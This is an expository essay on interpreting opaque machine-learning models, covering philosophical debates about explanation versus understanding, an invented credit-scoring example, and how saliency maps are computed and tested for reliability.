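# Understanding opaque models without a full explanation: visualisation, counterfactual probes and surrogate models

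## Opaque models and what explaining them would require

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which defendant will probably be arrested again. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples, whereas an older kind of program followed rules that somebody wrote down. Many of these functions are so large that nobody can give a true and usable account of why they produced a particular answer. People call a model opaque, or a black box, when a given person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Researchers have developed many techniques for partly understanding opaque models, and Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, say this work took off in about 2015. How useful the techniques are depends on what makes a model opaque,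 to whom it is opaque, and what a full explanation would have to contain.

### How a network turns an input into an output

The standard example of an opaque model is the deep neural network. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes such a network as units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and sends a signal on if the sum passes a threshold. For example, if a unit has a threshold of 0 and two incoming connections weighted 0.5 and −1, signals of 3 and 2 give 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the unit sends nothing. If the first signal is 5 instead, the sum is 0.5 and the unit sends a signal.

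The units are arranged in layers. The input layer receives the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output layer usually has one unit for each possible label, such as "cat" and "not cat". The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a deep network has at least two. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong.

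A network's developers know how each unit works, how the units connect and what every weight is, but they still cannot say why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat. One reason is that the computation is too long to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation epistemically opaque if it has too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time, and Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, apply the term both to the training of a network and to its later use. Some networks have hundreds of billions of connections, and a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than three thousand years to do a hundred billion multiplications.

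Even a much faster reader could not interpret the numbers, because they come without labels. A loan officer learns nothing from the statement "Unit 4,117 sent a signal of 0.82", even if it is true. Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists who know all of a model's parameters still cannot easily match the activity of its units to features that people recognise in the data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the internal states of language models as rich in information but opaque to a human reader as lists of raw numbers. Fleisher adds that even if researchers found out what each unit tracks, the property might be such an odd mixture that no human concept fits it.

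Researchers disagree about how permanent the lack of labels is. Cammarata's working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that people can now understand most single units, or neurons, even in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron responses had one main function and only 2–4% were hard to understand, though Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the chosen thresholds. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also finds that neurons can be described concisely and predicted. Meanwhile, two prominent teams that had hoped to reverse-engineer networks have turned to more immediate goals. Smith and seven colleagues announced the change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability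 team priorities update*, reported a similar one at Anthropic a year later. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because even with a good label on every neuron, somebody would still have to work out which of the many neurons active on one input mattered and how they combined.

### Opaque to whom

Fleisher, following Burrell, lists three sources of opacity: complexity that even the developers cannot understand; secrecy, where an owner keeps the code as a trade secret; and lack of expertise, where the workings are open to inspection but the person inspecting them has no training in reading them. A model can be opaque for one of these reasons without the others. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of a new arrest, is secret but not especially complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining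 Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, infers from its documentation that people could read it if the company published it. A large image network whose weights anybody can download is complicated but not secret.

Developers mostly struggle with a model's complexity. They want to know whether it gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. In a case Rudin cites, Zech and colleagues noticed that their medical network was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs.

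A doctor or loan officer who uses somebody else's model lacks the expertise to understand it, and the vendor often keeps its workings secret. Páez (2020) points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. They need to combine the output with things they know that the model does not contain. COMPAS, for example, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have instructions to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing.

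The person affected by a decision may face secrecy, complexity and their own lack of expertise together, and has the least power to overcome them. That person wants to know whether to contest the decision and what recourse they have, meaning steps that would lead to a better decision next time. A regulator may be able to force the owner to disclose its files, but would then face the same complexity as the developers. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* attributes the difficulty of questioning an algorithm's decisions to this mixture of complexity and proprietary secrecy.

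Whether a model is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it, and an explanation that helps a developer may be useless to a patient. Researchers have not always kept this in mind. Páez repeats a jibe by Miller and colleagues that people who build explanations of AI for themselves instead of for users are "the inmates running the asylum". *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) sets a more demanding test, which is whether affected parties, regulators and other outsiders can understand, discuss and potentially contest a model's decisions.

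### Explanation in the strict sense

Philosophers of science usually use "explanation" to mean an account of why something happened, which is narrower than the everyday sense that includes explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of police explaining a road accident by saying that the driver was speeding and there was ice on the road. In the strict sense, an explanation is a true statement of the causes, laws or mechanism that produced the outcome. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the most influential modern version in 1948. They required an argument whose premises are all true, include at least one law of nature, and logically entail the thing to be explained.

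Later philosophers attacked much of this, especially the demand for a law. They have found it harder to give up factivity, the demand that everything stated in an explanation be true. If the car's recorder shows that the driver was well under the limit, then "speeding and ice" does not explain the crash, even if it sounds natural and speeding caused ten other crashes on the same bend. Páez reports that the usual defence of factivity is that without it, one would have to accept the old phlogiston theory as a genuine explanation of burning.

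An explanation can be factive, or true, without being complete. The police can explain a car crash well without mentioning the tyres, the camber of the road or the physics of friction. *Explaining Explanations in AI* distinguishes full "scientific" causal explanations from partial "ordinary" ones. Truth alone, however, does not make a statement an explanation. It may be true that the car was blue, but this does not explain the crash. Similarly, a bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining how it came to look that way.

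The same conditions apply to a refused loan. Fleisher argues that if a bank tells an applicant her income was too low, it has given her the explanation it owes her only if low income did drive the decision. For a neural network, the full record of the arithmetic is always available in principle as a strictly true account. On roughly this basis, Erasmus and colleagues, whose view Beisbart and Räz report, hold that networks are explainable in the ordinary causal way and merely hard to understand. Páez disagrees. He thinks the weights and structure of a network cannot explain a specific decision, and he cites the randomness in training, among other things. Erasmus and colleagues seem to be right on this point, since randomness in training affects which weights result, but a finished classifier with fixed weights normally goes from input to output by steps that a computer can log. However, nobody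 can use such a log, and accounts short enough to use nearly always simplify, so they may not be strictly true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the resulting split between factivists, who hold that genuine understanding needs wholly true explanations, and non-factivists, who accept approximate ones.

### Probing a finished model, or using one that people can read

A post-hoc method is a technique for making a finished model more understandable without changing it. "Post-hoc account" is a neutral name for the method's output, which may or may not be an explanation in the strict sense. Some post-hoc methods need access to a model's internals, but many others, as Molnar and colleagues note, only alter the inputs and record how the outputs change. An outsider can therefore use these on a secret model as well as a complicated one, provided the owner allows enough queries.

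Local methods concern one output, such as the refusal of one applicant. Global methods concern the model's overall behaviour, such as which facts about applicants matter most on average. It is easy to mistake a finding about one output for a finding about the whole model, or the reverse, and this can lead to serious errors, as the small credit model below shows.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for high-stakes decisions the whole post-hoc enterprise is a mistake, not least because a simple stand-in for a complex model must be wrong somewhere. Her policy is to use only models that people can read in the first place. For data in the form of a table, that usually means a model with few terms, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Her best exhibit is a rival to COMPAS that an algorithm called CORELS produced from data on defendants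 in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The whole model consists of these rules, and on the Broward County data it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests a possible law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

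Most of this depends on whether making a model readable makes it less accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that for a large class of problems it does not. She reasons that where outcomes are noisy, so that two people with identical records may turn out differently, complex models fit the noise and do worse on new cases. Analysts then have to restrict themselves to simpler families of models, within which many different models do about equally well. If simple functions can approximate the complicated ones closely enough, some of the good models will be simple. Her evidence includes a credit scoring case in which Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair, Isaac, found that on the same data his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

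Rudin limits the claim herself. Complex networks dominate vision and language, where the input mostly fixes the right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models cannot adequately capture many real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, opaque or not. *No silver bullet* questions how readable these models are. The reasons a person reads off a decision tree or a list of rules can include any number of irrelevant conditions, so even these models need a computer to work out which conditions mattered. This objection is fair, but it hardly applies to a list of three rules. The case for Rudin's policy looks strong for lending and bail but is much weaker for photographs and text. The policy also offers little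 immediate help to an applicant facing a secret model that somebody else chose.

### A credit model small enough to check

An invented credit model makes it possible to try post-hoc methods where the right answer is known. Let *I* be an applicant's income and *D* the applicant's debt, both in thousands. The model computes a score

$$s = I - \frac{D^2}{10} - 30$$

and the lender approves the loan if *s* is at least 0. An applicant with *I* = 40 and *D* = 20 scores 40 − 40 − 30 = −30, and the lender refuses. The formula is visible to us but hidden from the people who probe the model, who can enter an income and a debt and see what comes back.

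By Rudin's standard this model is perfectly readable, and it is opaque only because it is secret. It is useful here because its formula gives the strict explanation of the refusal, so anyone can check a post-hoc account against it. The debt term cancels all of the applicant's income, leaving nothing to meet the fixed requirement of 30.

The squared debt also shows why local and global accounts differ. For this applicant, paying off one thousand of debt adds 3.9 points to the score, while earning another thousand adds 1. For an applicant who owes only 2 thousand, paying off one thousand adds 0.3 points, while earning another thousand still adds 1. Debt therefore matters more than income for the first applicant, but not for the second.

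Visualisation methods turn a model's behaviour into pictures, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected its label, or a curve showing how a lending model's average score changes with applicants' debt. Counterfactual probes search for a changed input that would have produced a different output, such as a lower debt at which the lender would have approved the loan. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the opaque model's outputs, either around a single case or across the whole range of inputs, and people study the simpler model in its place.

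## Whether understanding requires an explanation

The complete arithmetic behind a large network's output is accurate, but nobody can use it. If people can understand a thing only by grasping its explanation, then nobody understands such a network, and a heat map or a surrogate can at most make people feel as if they do. If understanding can come in other ways, post-hoc methods may provide it. Philosophers of science debated this question in general terms before they applied it to AI. Much of the debate goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Peter Lipton, whose paper "Understanding Without Explanation" appeared in 2009, after his death.

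### Lipton's examples

Lipton's *What Good Is an Explanation?* uses "understanding" to mean the value of having an explanation apart from its practical uses. His 2009 paper, whose argument Khalifa sets out in detail in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, is more definite. It holds that understanding why something happens is having the knowledge that a correct explanation would give. Lipton counted four kinds of such knowledge: knowledge of causes, of what had to happen, of what could have happened, and of how different things fit together (unification). He argued that explanations are one way to get this knowledge, but not the only way.

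Lipton's example for causes is the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. From Earth, Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards against the stars. Somebody who turns the handle of an orrery can see why this happens but still be unable to put it into words. He thought that an explanation has to be explicit, so this person understands without having one. The same is true of a scientist who has worked with a complicated machine long enough to know how it will behave but cannot say how she knows.

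To show that someone can understand why something is necessary without an explanation, he used an argument of Galileo's. Suppose that heavier things fall faster, and tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it cannot do both, how fast things fall cannot depend on their weight. Anyone who follows the argument knows that this conclusion must be true, although the argument only rules out the alternative, without giving a direct explanation.

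Lipton's example for possibility is a boxing match in which the better boxer has agreed to go down in the tenth round, but his opponent knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. A spectator who knows only about the deal knows that the weaker man would have won anyway, and Lipton thought this helped her understand why the weaker man won. For unification, he drew on Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists learn from worked examples to recognise new problems as similar to old ones without being able to state the similarity.

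People who probe an opaque model are mostly in the same position as the scientist with her machine. A broker who has sent hundreds of applications to the invented lender from the previous section may know quite well which ones will succeed without suspecting that the formula squares the debt.

### Two replies

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, denies that Lipton's cases show understanding without explanation. He argues that a person understands why something happens only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. On his view, the person with the orrery grasps such an explanation but cannot put it into words. The boxing spectator only thinks she understands, because the deal had nothing to do with the knockout. Galileo's argument relies on a hunch that a bit of rope makes no difference to how things fall. If that hunch is part of the correct physics, his reader has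 grasped part of an explanation. If it is not, the reader only feels they understand.

Strevens seems right about the boxing match. His answer on the orrery is also plausible, but it sets a much lower standard for what counts as an explanation. If explanations can be wordless, the broker may have one too, and Strevens and Lipton then disagree partly about what "explanation" means.

In another respect, Strevens requires more than knowledge. He imagines someone who has heard from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but who cannot see how. This person knows every part of the explanation and still does not understand. An engineer with a full printout of a network's weights is in much the same position, because she knows that the weights produce the label "cat" but cannot see how.

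Khalifa concedes that Lipton's cases are genuine understanding, but replies that for every such case there is a correct and reasonably good explanation, which somebody could know, that would give the same understanding and more. A spectator who knows about both the deal and the punch understands the result better than one who knows only about the deal. A lecturer who can work the orrery and describe what it shows understands everything the silent user does and can also put it into words. Galileo's argument rules out a rival account of falling, but a physicist who knows what forces act on the stones can rule it out too. Khalifa does not claim to have proved the general thesis, but wants to shift the burden of proof to those who think explanation is dispensable.

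Kelp (2015) objects in *Understanding Phenomena* that a person who already knows an explanation can improve their understanding by learning something that is not part of it. Suppose a teacher tells a student the correct account of falling. The student then hears Aristotle's rival account and cannot choose between them until she learns Galileo's argument. She now understands falling better, although the explanation she knows has not changed. Khalifa holds that knowing an explanation already involves being able to rule out its rivals, but this is doubtful when a person has taken the explanation on trust. Similarly, a doctor who has heard, correctly, that a network responds to the shape of the lungs understands the network better once somebody has ruled out that it responds to the word "portable" in the corner of the X-ray.

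### When the full explanation is too long

Khalifa counts an explanation as reasonably good if it is neither dreadful nor "superhumanly demanding". A log of a hundred billion multiplications is superhumanly demanding, so it cannot be the better explanation that his thesis requires. The thesis therefore holds for a large network only if a shorter explanation also exists. Khalifa notes that someone could accept Lipton's starting point and still think that some correct explanations are unknowable, and the explanation of a large network looks like a good candidate.

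However, an explanation can be true without being complete. Suppose the broker, who knows from experience which applications succeed, also learns that the model squares the debt. She now has an explanation that includes what she already knew and adds to it. The same is possible for a network whenever somebody can establish one short, true statement about what drove an output. Khalifa's thesis therefore probably holds for many outputs of many networks, but it is a modest claim, because an explanation can be better than tinkering alone and still be too poor to act on. And if an output came from thousands of tiny contributions, there may be no short, true statement to add.

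In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén thinks that explanation is the wrong thing to look for. His subject is objectual understanding, which means grasping how the parts of a system or subject depend on one another. On his account, a person understands something to the degree that their model of these dependences is accurate and comprehensive, and this includes knowing what does not depend on what. For example, physicists have measured a constant, roughly 1/137, that fixes the strength of electromagnetic forces, but no accepted theory explains its value. If nothing explains it, physicists who found that out would understand electromagnetism better. Similarly, finding out that a lender's score ignores age does not explain why the lender refused anybody, but it improves a person's understanding of the model. Dellsén's account suits opaque models well because it allows for partial understanding without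 requiring a full explanation first.

### Páez on what to aim for

Páez argues that people who work on opaque models should aim for understanding instead of explanation, and he gives three reasons. First, he believes that nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's particular decisions, whereas understanding can rest partly on statements that are not strictly true. Second, he wants methods to suit the people who will use them. Third, he thinks that explanation and trust are only loosely connected, because trust also depends on people's interests and on how much risk they will accept. Fleisher also treats understanding as the basic concept.

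Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, repeats a story in which conference attendees had to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% chance that the patient would die, and a robot surgeon, with a 2% chance. Nobody knew how the robot worked. All but one attendee chose the human. The robot's greater reliability was not enough to win their trust, but it is unclear from the story whether an explanation would have changed their minds.

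Páez takes several "alternative paths" to understanding from Lipton and others, and finds counterparts for them in AI:

- People can tinker, as they do when they change an applicant's debt and watch the decision.
- They can reason by analogy, as Darwin did when he compared natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals.
- They can learn from examples. Caruana and colleagues proposed that a medical model should show doctors the past patients whom it treats as most similar to the new one.
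- They can use simplified representations. A subway map distorts the distances between stations but has to get the lines and the stations right, and Páez sees surrogate models in much the same way.

Páez does not think that all these paths yield equal understanding. A person who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but does not understand why unless they can also say roughly what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Answering such questions requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works. He concludes that understanding one decision requires some objectual understanding of the model that made it.

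Páez has a low opinion of purely functional understanding, which means grasping what a system does and is for without grasping how it works. In an example he takes from psychology, an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her (functional), and also because a circuit has closed and connected the buzzer to the power (mechanistic). Many post-hoc methods only relate inputs to outputs, and he compares relying on them to trusting an oracle. His main worry is that a model's patterns may fail when new cases differ from the old data, and that someone with only functional understanding would not foresee this. He also fears that designers will oversimplify to please users, and that nobody can assign blame for a harmful decision if they know only how accurate the model used to be. He accepts that these concerns matter little for film recommendations.

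Páez lists tinkering as a path to understanding but later says that it yields only generalisations with a weak basis, and these claims are in tension. The invented credit model illustrates his worry. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand scores 10 with no debt and 8.4 with a debt of 4 thousand, a fall of 0.4 points for each thousand. Somebody who assumes that this rate continues will predict a score of 2, and an approval, for a debt of 20 thousand. The model actually gives −30, and the lender refuses. More tinkering would correct this mistake, since trying two or three larger debts would reveal the curve. Páez's doubt applies much more strongly to a photograph with a million pixels, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible changes.

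### Whether complexity can make a network unexplainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject Páez's starting point and hold that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. Their argument is clearest for Hempel's kind of explanation, the deduction from laws. If a fact follows from one law *L* and some observations, it still follows when we replace *L* with a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail it, so the longer version is still an explanation. For a network, the explanation lists every weight and connection, the values of the input, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable label. They say that complexity prevents understanding instead, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand.

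Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that this view is trivial if "explanation" means the causes of an output, known or not, because every output has causes. The view is false if it means that somebody can always write down a true description of those causes. Erasmus and colleagues avoid the trivial reading, because by "explanations" they mean texts that researchers can give. They doubt that people who call for explainable AI are asking for anything else. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers can give such a text for a network.

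Páez's main argument is that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because nobody has direct access to its hidden layers. He supports this with a textbook definition, under which a model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its weights. Deep networks usually fail this condition. For instance, if two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same outputs, so no amount of training data could favour one arrangement over the other.

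But this is a fact about what the training data determine, and it does not stop anyone from finding out which network is running. The computer reads the weights from a file to run the network, and a developer can read the same file. Boge remarks that, with enough time, looking up the detailed algorithm is usually no problem unless the code is proprietary. Páez's argument does apply to an applicant who faces a secret model, but because of secrecy rather than identifiability.

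Páez's other premise, from 2019, was that chance affects what many opaque models do. As the previous section noted, chance affects training but not normally a finished classifier, and Páez accepts the point about trained models in the later chapter. Some systems do add chance at the last step, such as language models that pick each next word by a weighted random draw, but their operators can fix or record the random numbers and repeat the computation.

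Páez's argument about laws is stronger. Hempel required laws to be general and to avoid reference to particular things, whereas a list of weights describes one artefact. Páez overstates this when he writes that there is nothing general in a trained model, since he also observes that a model covers infinitely many inputs and is like a law in that way. Still, "this lender's program squares the debt" is not a law of nature. The objection counts against fitting networks into Hempel's scheme, which most philosophers have abandoned, but it is much weaker against an account on which explanations show how the outcome would have differed if something else had changed. Páez agrees that such an account would have suited networks better.

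Páez also makes the familiar point that people cannot interpret the weights even when they can see all of them. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this, because it concerns understanding. Páez is therefore left with a practical argument. The true explanation exists, but nobody can use it, and that is reason enough to aim at understanding. It is not a reason to stop caring about truth, since his argument does not rule out accounts that are both true and short.

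### The search for mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are looking for such accounts by trying to find out which internal parts of a network do what. Philosophers have begun to work out what kind of explanation this would give. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take nearly the opposite view to Páez. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the work in three steps: breaking the network into parts such as neurons or circuits, finding out which part does which job, and putting the parts back together to see how they jointly produce the output.

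The last step is the difficult one. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise much work on explainable AI for dividing the problem into pieces and never showing how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to study organisms. They call their goal "functional understanding", but they mean a grasp of how a system is organised to do what it does. This is close to what Páez calls objectual understanding and far from the kind he dismisses.

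If this research succeeds, it will supply the shorter explanations that Khalifa's thesis requires. So far the evidence points to partial success. As the previous section described, researchers can now label many single neurons, but two leading teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. An explanation's usefulness also depends on its audience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes explanations for theorists, which develop through repeated experiment and revision, from explanations for people without special training. A correct circuit diagram may satisfy a theorist without helping a loan applicant understand the model's decision.

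### Judging understanding by success

Some philosophers ask what a person who understands something can do, rather than what understanding consists of. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that a person understands a system if they can correctly say what would happen if things were different, a view Páez adopts with some changes in the later chapter. Ylikoski adds that observers should judge this by the person's performance, not by guessing at what is in their head. Other signs of understanding include being able to repair a system, improve it or game it. Henk de Regt also treats understanding as a skill, but the criterion Dellsén quotes from him still requires an explanation based on a theory that scientists find intelligible.

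Supporters of the test disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski take understanding to be factive and want the answers to be correct. De Regt asks only that theories fit the evidence and be consistent, and Páez agrees with him because many claims about what would have happened cannot be checked. This is a serious difficulty for history or climate science but a small one for a finished model, because anyone with access can enter the changed input and see the output.

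Strevens and Kelp would both object to defining understanding as success. Strevens points out that a person may understand the tides without being able to construct the explanation from gravitational physics, and he regards such abilities as strong evidence of understanding but not as a requirement for it. Kelp imagines a completely passive being that knows everything but cannot draw inferences, and he thinks it would still understand everything. These are good objections to the definition, but comparing post-hoc methods requires only good evidence of understanding, and real people, such as loan applicants, are unlike Kelp's imagined being.

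A more practical danger is that people may pass the test without understanding. The broker could have memorised old cases, so an examiner should ask about applications she has never seen. The person who assumed a steady fall of 0.4 points would do well on small debts and badly on large ones, so the questions should also cover debts outside the usual range. Anyone who answers them all correctly has passed, even if they learned how the model behaves only from its inputs and outputs. Páez would once have called that merely functional understanding. But his strongest complaint about such understanding was that it fails when the cases change, and an examiner can test for that with new cases.

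## Heat maps of a single input

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel or patch of a picture according to an estimate of how much it affected one output of the model. Researchers use this estimate because they can't test every possible change to a photograph with a million pixels. The map explains only the model's output for that picture, not its behaviour in general. Methods differ in what they count as "affecting" the output, so two correctly computed maps of the same decision can disagree.

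### Three ways to make a map

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. A gradient map shows how sensitive one of these scores is to each pixel. The program runs the picture through the network, takes the score *S* for one label, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how fast *S* would change if pixel *i* became slightly brighter:

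$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every pixel. In the invented credit model, the gradient is 1 for income and −*D*/5 for debt, which is −4 for the applicant who owes 20 thousand.

The covering method needs no access to the model's internals. A program puts a plain patch over one part of the picture, runs the model again, records how far the score drops, and moves the patch along. Suppose a picture has nine cells, with brightness from 0 (black) to 9 (white):

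$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\2&6&1\\8&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A hidden formula computes the score for "horse" by adding the brightness of the centre cell to three times the brightness of the bottom-left cell, which gives 6 + 24 = 30. Blacking out the centre leaves 24, a drop of 6. Blacking out the bottom-left corner leaves 6, a drop of 24. The other seven cells make no difference, so the heat map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&6&0\\24&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

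and it correctly exposes the formula's dependence on the corner. A gradient map of this picture would have 1 in the centre and 3 in the corner. It would have the same numbers if the corner were black, although the corner would then add nothing to the score.

The results depend on the colour of the patch. With a mid-grey patch of brightness 5, the drops shrink to 1 and 9, and a white patch raises the score by 3 in both places. The method can also miss a cue that appears twice. If the formula used only the brighter of the two bottom corners, and both were equally bright, covering them one at a time would not change the score, so the map would be blank.

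The third method, Grad-CAM, comes from Selvaraju and colleagues and uses a layer deep inside a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the calculation as

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

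Here $A^k$ is the grid from filter *k* and *Z* is its number of cells. The program finds each grid's weight $\alpha_k$, the average effect of its cells on the score. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose one two-by-two grid has a 4 in the bottom-left cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 2, while another has a 1 in every cell and a weight of −1. The totals are 8 − 1 = 7 in the bottom left and −1 elsewhere, so only the bottom left is highlighted. Finally, the program stretches the small grid to the size of the picture, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

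### The horse photographs

The best-known success came from a fourth technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It works backwards from the final score, dividing it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the shares add up to the score. In the nine-cell picture, it would give 6 to the centre and 24 to the corner.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were accurate on horses, but on some horse photographs the network's map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector map was brightest on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which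 people had overlooked because nobody looks through a dataset of that size.

The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's "horse" decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the map, but the researchers needed the map to know what to cut out.

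The map worked here because the cue was in a small area with little else in it, and anyone looking there could see at once what it was and that it had nothing to do with horses. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that a single test image can be enough to expose the fault in an extreme case like this. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes an anomaly detector, a quite different system, whose maps also showed the tag.

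Lapuschkin and colleagues also report a cue that they missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the mostly plain blue padding that a program had added to the borders of the photographs to make them square. They found this only after using software to group maps with similar patterns. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

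### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look convincing and have almost nothing to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in 2018 using Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end, and compared new maps with the originals after each step. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

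Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Part of the appeal of these two methods is their crisp outlines, but an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, produces very similar ones.

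The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training pictures and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero.

Results were mixed for methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline picture, often black, to the real picture, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two pictures. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, although the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. The nine-cell picture shows why the outline remained. Four of its cells are black, so multiplying by brightness gives zero there for any weights, and the bright corner tends to stand out.

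Defenders of heat maps can fairly reply that the check counts against only some methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified during the backward pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps keep a bird's outline after several blocks of the network are randomised, and offered a corrected version that loses much of the outline. LRP exposed the horse tag, so a method with this weakness can still be useful if somebody follows it up by editing the picture.

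Passing the weight-randomisation check proves little by itself, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the check as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion. It randomised the weights of its own image model, found that the maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses.

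### Moving the zero point

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed how the computer stored the pictures without changing the model's behaviour. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. To make a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. Both networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy, so one might expect their heat maps to be the same too.

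Shifting the input did not change the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation maps, but it did change the maps from LRP, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. For example, if the score is 3*x* and a single pixel has the value 1, gradient times input gives 3. After the shift, the pixel's value is 0 and the formula for the score is 3*x* + 3. The score is still 3, but gradient times input now gives 0.

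Using a black picture as the baseline protected integrated gradients against this shift, but not against one that added a checkerboard pattern to every picture. The researchers also used a hand-drawn cat to build a shift that would force a chosen pattern into the heat map of a digit.

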